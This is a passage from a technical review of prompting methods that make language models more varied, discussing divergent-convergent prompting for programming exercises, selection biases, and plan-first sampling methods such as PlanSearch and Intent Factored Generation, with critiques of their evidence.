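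An earlier prompt also used Guilford's distinction. *MacGyver* (2023) gave models practical problems to solve with whatever objects were at hand. The prompt had the model describe what each object could do and decide whether it was useful before writing the steps of a solution. This made the solutions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 more feasible and more efficient. But a practical problem needs only one solution that works, and the study judged solutions on that basis. It didn't test whether repeated attempts would differ.

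### Settling on an idea too early

Nguyen and Singla argue that a model given all the requirements at once tries to satisfy them all immediately. This leads to what they call premature convergence, where the model settles on an idea that obviously fits and never gets to the less obvious ones.

Some invented numbers show how it could happen. Say that a model with only the theme of cooking to go on thinks of an oven timer 20% of the time, and of sixteen odder ideas 5% of the time each. The exercise has to teach loops, which repeat a piece of code. A countdown suggests a loop at once, so give the timer a fit of 0.9 and each odd idea a fit of 0.1. If the model weighs theme and concept together, the probability of idea i is

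P(i) ∝ P(i | theme) × fit(i).

The timer's weight is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the other sixteen ideas have a combined weight of 16 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.08. The timer's probability therefore rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%, even though the theme is still cooking.

With the same numbers, a staged prompt can also make answers more alike. If the model draws fifteen ideas from the theme alone, about 96% of the lists will include the timer (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If it then picks the idea that fits loops most easily, it will choose the timer from every one of those lists, raising the timer's share of answers from 69% to 96%. Postponing the constraint helps only if the second stage adapts an unusual idea to the constraint, rather than choosing one that already fits.

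### A stew stirred on prime-numbered minutes

Nguyen and colleagues show one run in which the theme is cooking and the concept is loops. The prompt opens with the two stages. In the first, the model must list "wildly different and underexplored" things related to the theme and ignore the programming concept. In the second, it selects one idea and connects it with the concept. If it can't connect them, it may go back to the list and try another idea. The full task instructions come next, including the concept, and are identical to those in the direct prompt.

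The model, Qwen3-235B, listed fifteen ideas in this run. They included a kitchen appliance that whispers recipes at midnight, a stew that turns bitter unless someone stirs it at prime-numbered intervals, and a garden whose vegetables grow only when spoken to in rhyming couplets. It chose the stew. In the finished exercise, the student writes a function that takes a cooking time in minutes and returns the stew's bitterness, which goes up by one on every minute that isn't prime. A stew cooked for ten minutes has a bitterness of 6, because minutes 1, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 aren't prime.

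The story is original, but the programming task is a standard exercise in counting numbers that aren't prime. The plot is also slightly inconsistent, since a cook who stirs exactly as instructed still ends up with a bitter stew. The solution needs an "if" test as well as a loop, although the prompt asked for loops only and the study treats such tests as a separate concept. Neither paper separately measures how much the solutions vary, although that variation matters to a teacher who wants students to practise different kinds of loop.

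The model produces a single response with five fields, which it fills in this order: divergent thinking, convergent thinking, description, tests and solution. The list of ideas therefore comes before the exercise and can influence it. However, the model reads the whole prompt, including the concept, before it writes the first idea. It is instructed to ignore the concept, but it may not be able to do so completely.

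The preprint's examples suggest that the model doesn't ignore the programming concept while brainstorming about the theme, as it is supposed to. In one example, the theme is superheroes, the concept is lists and the model plays a scientist who studies ageing. While brainstorming, it proposes a hidden list of silent mutants, a list of power thresholds, a list of heroes who lost their powers after 30 and a list of gene-edited infants, along with a database and a blacklist. Its final exercise is to find the heroes in a list whose power has dropped below 50. "List" is an ordinary word and one example proves little, but this looks more like brainstorming about superheroes and lists than about superheroes alone.

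The effect is less clear in another run with the same theme and concept but no persona. Its ten ideas include a weather forecast for emotional storms and a traffic jam of flying sidekicks, which have no obvious connection with lists. The idea the model chose does involve a list, because it is about a retired superhero who catalogues socks taken from defeated villains.

### Twelve distinct exercises where other prompts gave eight

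In the 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues combined four themes (cooking, science fiction, superheroes and board games) with five introductory concepts (variables, selection statements, loops, lists and strings). For each of the 20 combinations, Qwen3-235B wrote up to 50 exercises with each of three prompts: the direct prompt, the same prompt preceded by "Think step by step", and CreativeDC. The temperature was 1.0 throughout.

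Fifty exercises generated with CreativeDC contained about 12 distinct usable ones, measured by the Vendi score after removing exercises that failed the quality checks. Fifty from either the direct or the step-by-step prompt contained about 8. CreativeDC scored higher at every set size from ten to fifty, and the differences were statistically significant. Each exercise came from a separate call with the same prompt, so CreativeDC increased across-session diversity. List-and-revise prompting barely increased this kind of diversity in GPT-4o.

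Three people with experience teaching programming, none of them an author of the study, then sorted exercises into groups of similar ones without knowing which prompt had produced each. For fifty exercises, they made about 16 groups of usable ones from CreativeDC and about 9 from step-by-step prompting. By then, the number of groups was still rising for CreativeDC but had nearly stopped growing for step-by-step prompting. These counts are higher than the Vendi scores partly because each group counts as one regardless of its size, whereas rare items add little to the Vendi score.

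The human result is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't depend on embeddings, but it is narrow. Each evaluator saw a different theme, so we can't check whether two people would have grouped the same exercises the same way. All three saw only exercises on variables. The preprint had found that CreativeDC produced its most novel exercises for simpler concepts such as variables, so the gap may be smaller for loops or lists.

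The evaluators also compared twenty pairs of exercises each, with one exercise from each prompt in every pair, and chose the CreativeDC exercise as more novel in 58 of 60 comparisons (96.67%). This measures novelty rather than diversity, since fifty similar stories about enchanted stews could each be judged more novel than a plain recipe exercise. Only CreativeDC's prompt asked for unusual ideas, so the result mainly shows that the model followed that instruction.

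Finally, each evaluator solved and rated three exercises from each prompt, which makes nine per prompt. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

| | Step-by-step | CreativeDC |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Relevant to the theme | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Relevant to the concept | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Comprehensible | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Interesting | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Solved by the evaluator | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Average time, in minutes | 3.84 | 3.38 |

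Nine exercises are too few to show that CreativeDC's are better made, and the two sets differed by only one in the number solved. The ratings do make it unlikely that the extra variety came from unusable exercises, and both sets got the same difficulty rating. Students, the intended users, did not take part.

### A hundred exercises, with and without personas

The 2025 preprint used the same model and the same 20 combinations but collected 100 exercises for each. It also ran every prompt again with a random persona in each call. In the table, diversity is the average cosine distance between exercises on the same theme and concept. Novelty is the distance from an exercise to the nearest one from the other prompts. The last column gives the percentage of exercises that passed all the quality checks.

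| Prompt | Diversity | Novelty | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.46 | 0.20 | 92.95 |
| Step-by-step | 0.46 | 0.18 | 91.35 |
| CreativeDC | 0.54 | 0.30 | 90.85 |
| Direct, with personas | 0.49 | 0.22 | 91.80 |
| Step-by-step, with personas | 0.52 | 0.23 | 89.70 |
| CreativeDC, with personas | 0.56 | 0.31 | 89.65 |

CreativeDC without personas produced more varied exercises than either of the other prompts did with them. For the fitness products, by contrast, ordinary personas made sessions differ from one another far more than list-and-revise prompting did. A persona's job and hobbies may matter less when the theme is already fixed. Personas also changed the wording of the exercises more than their content. With the direct prompt, they raised the share of distinct word sequences from 0.74 to 0.81, matching CreativeDC without personas, but raised the average distance in meaning only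 from 0.46 to 0.49. This may be partly because the instruction told the model to use the persona's language.

Adding personas to CreativeDC brought a small further gain, but its lead over step-by-step prompting shrank from 0.08 to 0.04. Personas and CreativeDC may partly work in the same way, by making each call start somewhere different.

The choice of prompts gave CreativeDC an advantage in the novelty scores, regardless of its exercises. Nguyen and Singla compared each prompt's output with the output of all the others. The direct and step-by-step prompts are almost identical, so an exercise from one could easily have a close match from the other, but no other prompt was that similar to CreativeDC. If the study had included a slightly reworded version of CreativeDC, its novelty would probably have fallen too. The diversity scores don't have this problem because they compare exercises only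 within one prompt's output.

CreativeDC's advantage also grew with the number of exercises. Its Vendi score was 24% higher than that of step-by-step prompting for ten exercises and 72% higher for a hundred. Nguyen and Singla describe this as faster scaling, but a fixed difference in the number of available ideas would produce much the same pattern. If one prompt draws on 10 equally likely ideas and another on 17, the formula that Meincke and colleagues used for product ideas gives about 6.3 distinct ideas from the first and 7.6 from the second after ten draws, a lead of 20%. After a hundred draws, both sets of ideas are nearly exhausted and the lead is 70%. The lead is smaller after ten draws because neither prompt has yet produced many repeats. CreativeDC therefore helps a teacher more with a large bank of exercises than with a single worksheet.

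The usability figures cover only exercises whose solutions passed the accompanying tests. The researchers discarded the rest before scoring and generated replacements until they had 100. A prompt that produced many more broken exercises could therefore still get the same score, and the preprint doesn't give the number discarded for each prompt. Among the exercises that remained, CreativeDC's usability rate was about two percentage points below the direct prompt's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

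The cooking theme gave the most usable exercises but the least varied ones, while science fiction and superheroes gave more variety. Everyday subjects may offer fewer situations that sound natural in an exercise.

### What else the prompt changes

CreativeDC clearly produces more varied exercises than the two prompts it was compared with, but it is much less clear that separating the stages is the reason, because CreativeDC differs from the other prompts in at least four ways.

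- It tells the model to ignore the programming concept at first.
- It asks repeatedly for unusual, surprising and diverse ideas. The direct and step-by-step prompts never ask for anything creative.
- It makes the model write many candidates, fifteen in the stew example, before choosing one.
- It makes the model write a lot of text before the exercise begins.

Any of the last three could raise variety without the first. Requests for unusual ideas are the least likely to explain the whole effect, because in Carichon and colleagues' experiments they moved ideas away from the usual ones more than away from each other. But CreativeDC also asks for ideas that differ from one another, and such instructions have worked better elsewhere.

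The number of candidate ideas could matter a good deal. The direct prompt uses the model's first idea, which is usually obvious, as the one-idea sessions of Terwiesch and colleagues suggested. CreativeDC makes the model come up with more ideas after the first, and would do so even if the model thought about loops the whole time.

Writing extra text first could make answers more varied through randomness alone. A model that answers directly settles on a story within a sentence or so, after only a few random draws. Listing fifteen ideas first takes several hundred draws, each of which can affect later ones, so two calls have many more chances to diverge. The list would then work rather like the random string in String Seed of Thought. Step-by-step prompting only partly controls for this. It also makes the model write something first, but the papers don't compare the lengths, and the reasoning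 may start with the requirements and go straight to the usual idea.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time to see what each contributes, would help settle this, but neither paper includes one. The table lists a series of prompts that would isolate each part.

| Prompt | Several candidates first? | Asks for unusual ideas? | Concept set aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step (tested) | No | No | No |
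| Direct, plus a request for unusual ideas | No | Yes | No |
| List of ideas for the theme and concept | Yes | No | No |
| The same list, with a request for unusual ideas | Yes | Yes | No |
| CreativeDC (tested) | Yes | Yes | By instruction |
| List written in a separate call that never mentions the concept | Yes | Yes | Completely |

The last three rows matter most. If the fourth prompt did as well as CreativeDC, setting the concept aside would have contributed nothing. If the sixth did better than both, the separation would be useful, and CreativeDC would achieve only part of it. The lists should be the same length for all of these prompts, so that the amount of text doesn't vary too.

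Ibrahim and colleagues made this kind of comparison, testing their instruction to stand out and their five planned directions separately and together. The figures are average distances between answers, combined across the three models and three kinds of task, and averaged over samples of different sizes.

| | No instruction to stand out | Instruction to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all calls | 0.36 | 0.41 |
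| Five planned directions | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The instruction to be different added about 0.05 and the planned directions added about 0.15, and each added nearly as much when combined with the other as it did alone. So the instruction doesn't explain the effect of planning. But the large gain from planning came without setting any requirement aside. The planning call contained the entire task, including the limit of eight sentences for stories or six words for slogans, and the planner had to avoid directions that would make the task harder to satisfy.

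This makes it plausible that CreativeDC's gain also comes mainly from laying out options, and that the instruction to ignore the concept adds little. The comparison isn't exact, though. A length limit restricts a slogan's form but probably has little effect on its subject. A programming concept determines which stories will work, so postponing it could matter more. With the slogans, software also assigned the directions in equal numbers, while CreativeDC lets the model choose.

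### Choosing one idea from the list

That choice can undo everything the first stage achieved. Suppose the model writes the same fifteen ideas in every call. If it chose evenly among them, the exercises would contain 15 effectively distinct ideas. If it chose one favourite 80% of the time and divided the rest evenly, the entropy formula behind the Vendi score gives

exp(−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log(0.2/14)) ≈ 2.8.

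The list is as varied as before, but the variety the user gets from it is equivalent to fewer than three ideas. A weaker preference also reduces the variety the user gets.

| How often the favourite wins | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 15 | 15 |
| 58% | 6.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 1.4 |

A favourite at 80% is a plausible assumption. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies across all models, including "hammer" at 95% and "Sahara" at 99%. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. But those models answered from memory, and choosing from a written list of odd ideas may be different.

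There is also evidence that models are bad at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o answered heads on 85% of coin flips. When asked for a random number other than 42, its usual answer, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. The study also asked GPT-4o to choose according to given probabilities and scored how far its choices were from them, with 0 being a perfect match. Plain requests scored 0.52. Giving the model an explicit procedure for drawing at random only lowered the score to 0.48, because the procedure needed a random number and the model's random numbers were skewed. When GPT-4o instead wrote out a list of examples in one reply, the score was 0.03. Models seem to list options well but choose among them badly, and CreativeDC has them choose after listing.

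CreativeDC doesn't call for a random choice, so the model can choose an idea for a reason, and the reasons given in the printed runs are mostly about convenience. The stated reasons are that the stew "naturally maps" to loops, that the sock catalogue is quirky and needs only lists, and that the ageing heroes fit lists perfectly. The oven timer in the invented example was chosen for the same kind of reason. None of the printed runs shows the model trying an idea, failing and going back to its list of ideas.

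The damage to variety depends on how much the lists differ between calls. If a favourite idea appears on only a quarter of the lists and the model picks it 80% of the time when it appears, it accounts for 20% of the exercises. A preference for a position on the list does even less damage. The model chose the second idea in both printed runs with numbered lists. If it always did so, the exercises could be as varied as the ideas that come second. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that tuned models asked for an arbitrary number systematically avoid the first option, the last option and round values. It suggests that the same could happen when models select among equivalent candidates, though it tested only numbers.

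Some favourites also depend on how the question is asked. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to make 4,442 random choices, then put each choice in thirty everyday situations. A small Olmo 3 model always chose the monarch when asked for a popular butterfly, and still did so in 93% of the situations, such as picking one for a birthday invitation. Its choice of 42 as a random number fell from 73% to 13%. Across the four models, only about a quarter of the strong favourites persisted in the everyday situations. Writing a list first also changes the situation in which the model chooses, so it might remove many favourites but leave the most persistent ones. That would be consistent with a prompt that helps but still produces many duplicates.

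CreativeDC still repeats many ideas. Its fifty or fewer exercises fall into sixteen groups, so about three exercises share each idea. Either the model keeps listing the same ideas or it keeps choosing the same ones from its lists, and the remedy depends on which. The papers don't report how varied the lists are, but every response includes its list, so anyone with the outputs could compare the variety of the ideas listed with that of the ideas chosen.

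If the exercises are similar because of how the model chooses among ideas, software can choose instead. For closed models, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* recommends drawing the random number outside the model and passing in the result. For programming exercises, one call would list ideas about cooking, with the programming concept left out of the prompt. A random number generator would pick an idea, and a second call would turn it into an exercise on loops. If an idea couldn't be made to work, the software would draw another. This version would pick the idea about vegetables that respond to rhyming couplets as often as the one about stew, so it would need the same quality checks and would probably discard more exercises before reaching fifty that a class could use.

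## Choosing an approach before solving a problem

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a solution by comparing the answer with the known one or running the program on test cases, whereas a teacher has to judge whether a varied set of exercises is good. Varied attempts are useful when a computer can check them, even if most fail, because one success is enough. Several methods therefore have a model write down an approach before the solution.

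### One success in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

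Suppose a problem has five plausible approaches, only one of which can work, and the model carries out the working approach correctly half the time. Ten attempts that use the same wrong approach all fail. If the model instead tries each approach twice, its two attempts with the working approach give it a 1 − 0.5², or 75%, chance of at least one success.

Spreading the attempts also has a cost. Suppose the model's favourite approach is the right one for 40% of such problems.

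| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite approach | 20% | 40% |
| Two attempts with each of five approaches | 10% | 75% |

A user who wants one answer does better with the favourite, and a user who can test ten does better with the spread.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested this on real problems. They collected 469 maths problems, each with at least three approaches that a small model could carry out. Three other models solved problems by following these approaches. Sets of solutions that covered more approaches had higher pass@k than sets of equal size and average quality that covered fewer. The benefit depends on the model being able to carry out the alternatives, which the choice of problems ensured.

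### Searching over plans

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) introduced PlanSearch, an early method of this kind, in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. They first tested how much a program's success depends on the idea behind it. GPT-4o-mini wrote five ideas for each of 75 programming problems and 25 programs for each idea. The success rates for individual ideas clustered towards 0% and 100%, so success depended largely on the idea, and generating more programs from a bad one would rarely help.

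PlanSearch varies the ideas in steps:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem.
2. Software forms every combination of up to two observations, including none. Four observations give 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the software combines those in the same way.
4. The model turns each result into a plan. It then has to suppose that the plan is wrong and write another.
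5. It turns each plan into pseudocode (an outline of the program) and then into Python.

This usually gives 300 to 400 programs per problem. Wang and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling, in which the model is asked for a program many times, and with a simpler method called IdeaSearch. In IdeaSearch, one call describes a solution in words and a separate call writes the code. The table gives the percentage of recent competition problems solved.

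| Model | Repeated sampling, pass@1 | Repeated sampling, pass@200 | IdeaSearch, pass@200 | PlanSearch, pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

On the first four models, IdeaSearch alone achieved between half and four-fifths of PlanSearch's gain, so writing the idea down first accounts for much of the benefit. PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, as in the invented example. When Wang and colleagues discarded programs that failed a few public tests, pass@1 rose well above that of repeated sampling. With this filter, PlanSearch on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.1% of problems within 20 submissions.

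The table overstates PlanSearch's advantage because it counts attempts rather than computation. A PlanSearch program took about 1,428 tokens, compared with 244 for an ordinary one. When Wang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, PlanSearch did better only above about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for seven PlanSearch programs or 41 ordinary ones.

The last row matters most for current models. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, gained only half a percentage point. It had less room to improve, and its reasoning may already have covered several ideas.

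### Stating the intent, then the answer

Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, use the two steps to control randomness. The model first samples a short intent i from the prompt p, such as a few keywords or a summary. It then samples the response r from the prompt and the intent together:

i ~ M(p), then r ~ M(p, i).

Each step has its own temperature. A high temperature suits the intent because changing a single keyword can change what the whole answer is about, and because the intent has few tokens that could go wrong. The answer gets a lower temperature because it is longer. If a high temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being nonsense, a ten-token intent will be free of nonsense 90% of the time, but a 300-token answer only 5% of the time.

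For code, Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 182 competition problems, with temperatures tuned on earlier problems.

| Problems solved | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without intents | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| With intents | 30 | 50 | 55 |

As with PlanSearch, there were fewer successes on the first attempt and more by the tenth, but a lead of seven problems on one model is modest. The best temperatures were also close, at 0.73 for intents and 0.60 for code, compared with 0.52 without intents.

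In this test, the intents were comments in the code, one for every one to three lines. For mathematics, the model stated an intent before each step of its reasoning. Neither version makes the model commit to an overall approach at the start, although the first comment or step may have that effect.

On a standard set of maths problems, intents raised pass@k for every k tested. With a small Qwen model, using the same temperature for both steps worked just as well, so the extra randomness in the intents didn't help there. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that the maths solutions were much the same in substance with and without intents, but that intents led the model to take smaller, clearer steps. Part of the gain in maths therefore probably comes from better execution rather than more varied approaches. On code, separate temperatures did help, and the equal-temperature version did better than no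 intents but worse than the full method.

The dialogue experiment is closer to choosing an idea first, because each reply had one set of keywords. Ahmed and colleagues added keywords to the replies in a preference dataset and trained a model on it with DPO. At any given level of diversity, a reward model scored this model's replies higher than those of a model trained without keywords. Here another language model judged which replies were similar, so the result doesn't depend on embeddings. A model trained to write reader comments on news articles showed a similar advantage, staying more coherent at high levels of diversity.

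Ahmed and colleagues warn that, for reasoning problems, the method is useful only with a reliable way to check answers. They also used it to train models on the models' own successful attempts, which worked for mathematics but failed on a multiple-choice test. With four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

### One response or several calls

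CreativeDC does every step in one response, including choosing an idea. PlanSearch uses separate calls and turns every plan into code, so the model never has to choose. An idea the model would usually pick therefore can't displace the others on the list, although the model can still write similar plans.

In an indirect comparison by Wang and colleagues, IdeaSearch, which splits the work between two calls, did somewhat better than a prompt that had the model reason and write the code in one response. The researchers suggest that the split caused the improvement, but the prompts also differed.

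Separate calls also allow a different model to do each stage. *RLAD*, by Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), trains one small model to write hints for a maths problem, such as a useful lemma or a common mistake, and another to solve the problem with a hint. When the researchers gave the hints to a much stronger model, o4-mini, its pass@1 on competition problems rose from 80.4% to 85.8% and its pass@4 from 84.8% to 90.0%. Separating the stages also means that a good plan can be reused when the code written from it fails. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a programming problem that Qwen3-8B could not solve even with its own plan, but that another model solved with the same plan.

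Qu and colleagues also tested whether hints help when the total number of solutions is fixed, by comparing n² solutions without hints with n solutions for each of n hints. The hints raised the share of problems solved from 65% to 71% at one total and from 82% to 87% at a larger one. The two sets of solutions came from differently trained models, but the models were almost equally accurate without hints, so the hints probably account for most of the gain. The comparison doesn't count the computation used to write the hints.

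Hints can also lower accuracy. Before this training, the small model scored 86% on an easier competition without hints and 78% with them. When a model usually picks the right approach by itself, a hint is more likely to replace a good approach with a worse one.

The basic method in *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) needs no special training. The model lists concepts or theorems that might apply, one after another, then writes solutions based on each. Compared with repeated sampling, this raised pass@50 by about 21.6% on average.

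Some of these gains might come from any relevant change to the prompt. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) varied the prompts between attempts, without a planning stage, and reported relative gains in pass@100 of 9.5% on code and 9.6% on mathematics. PlanSearch's relative gains over repeated sampling were 20% to 39% on the four models without built-in reasoning. The models and problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but a fair test of staging should include a condition with varied prompts and no stages.

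Models that reject changes to temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra, cannot use a separate temperature for each stage. Separate calls, outside selection and a different model for each stage still work with them.

### Hiding the goal from the first call

In all these methods, the model sees the whole problem while it plans. Experiments with them therefore test whether writing an approach first helps, but not whether it helps to set requirements aside.

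The divergent-convergent prompt in *MacGyver* doesn't set the constraints aside either, since the model has to know the goal to decide which objects are useful. One puzzle is to heat a pizza in a hotel room with objects that include an iron, foil and a kettle, and a good answer is to wrap the pizza in foil and iron it. On 180 solvable puzzles, the prompt raised GPT-4's share of efficient solutions by 6.5 percentage points and cut its share of infeasible ones by 4.3 points. Asking the model to check and correct each step of a finished solution raised the efficient share by only 2.2 points but cut the infeasible share by 9.7. Considering the options first seems to help a model find a more efficient solution, while checking afterwards catches more impossible steps.

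In *Beyond One Path*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) hid the goal. They built ten text-based puzzle games with 56 possible solution paths in total. In one game, the player must deal with a beehive and can put on protective clothing, make smoke from a newspaper, call a number on a flyer or lure the bees to a tree. Each model played each game four times, and the researchers blocked each path after it had worked once.

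Their method, ReDNA, records failed actions for each object. After enough failures on one object, it gives a language model only the scene, the tools and the possible actions, and asks for two to four things to try. It then makes another call that includes the goal and the failures to pick one. The table shows how many of the 56 paths each method found. EscapeAgent is an earlier method for similar games.

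| Model | Ordinary agent | EscapeAgent | ReDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 37 | 41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 23 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 34 | 36 |

People found about 45 on average. Park and colleagues credit separating the inputs, and an ablation on GPT-5.4 partly supports this explanation. The record of failures alone raised the total from 27 to 33, and adding the two calls raised it to 38.

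But the ablation doesn't include a call that proposes several actions with the goal in view, so the last five paths could come from having several candidates rather than from hiding the goal. The CreativeDC studies have the same gap. The goal also wasn't well hidden. In the beehive game, one suggestion from the call that was meant to leave out the goal was to spray the hive with a hose.

Park and colleagues also tried the method on a standard creativity test, which involves thinking of unusual uses for an object. Average originality rose from 2.91 to 3.77. But the prompt for the second call included earlier uses and an instruction about creativity, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the separation either.

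### Different plans, same solution

A list of plans can look varied even when every plan relies on the same idea. Park and colleagues found that when a game blocked one way of solving a problem, models tended to switch tools but keep the same principle. For example, Claude considered using detergent, a metal pipe, a coin and other items on a rusty gate, but always to loosen or force it.

Training can make a model use fewer approaches. Lee and colleagues counted the distinct approaches in sets of 16 correct maths solutions from a small Qwen model. The base model averaged 2.30 per set, and training it with rewards for correct answers reduced this to 1.79. Adding a reward for differences in wording made the wording more varied but reduced the average further, to 1.52. About 81% of the increase in textual variety came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. When the researchers instead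 rewarded approaches that a language model judged to be different, the trained model learned what that judge would accept as different, but the average fell to between 1.4 and 1.5 according to another judge.

A truly different plan can also have no effect because the model ignores it. Wang and colleagues added the pseudocode step to PlanSearch partly because a model may return to its usual solution when it writes the code. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) measured this problem by telling models which kind of algorithm to use. The programs matched the request 93.8% of the time when it named the model's usual kind, and 34.7% of the time when it named another kind that people had used successfully, up from 15.4% with no instruction.

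Showing the model its earlier solutions and asking for a different one worked better. Prompted this way, Gemma 4 31B produced about 70% as much variety as an equal number of human solutions, measured by a Vendi score based on algorithms. Ordinary sampling from the most varied of 24 models reached about a third of the human score. Ordinary solutions pooled from all 24 models were also less varied than Gemma's solutions with this prompt.

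*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it found that the choice of model affected the similarity of programs much more than the prompting strategy did. But it compared the text and structure of the code, which can differ even when two models write the same algorithm, and it reports that most of the differences were superficial.

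Training a model to use the plan it receives may reduce the problem. Qu and colleagues rewarded their solver only for problems it solved with a hint. They had o4-mini judge 200 pairs of hints and solutions. Solutions matched their own hint more often than an unrelated one, and solutions based on different hints were less alike than solutions written without hints.
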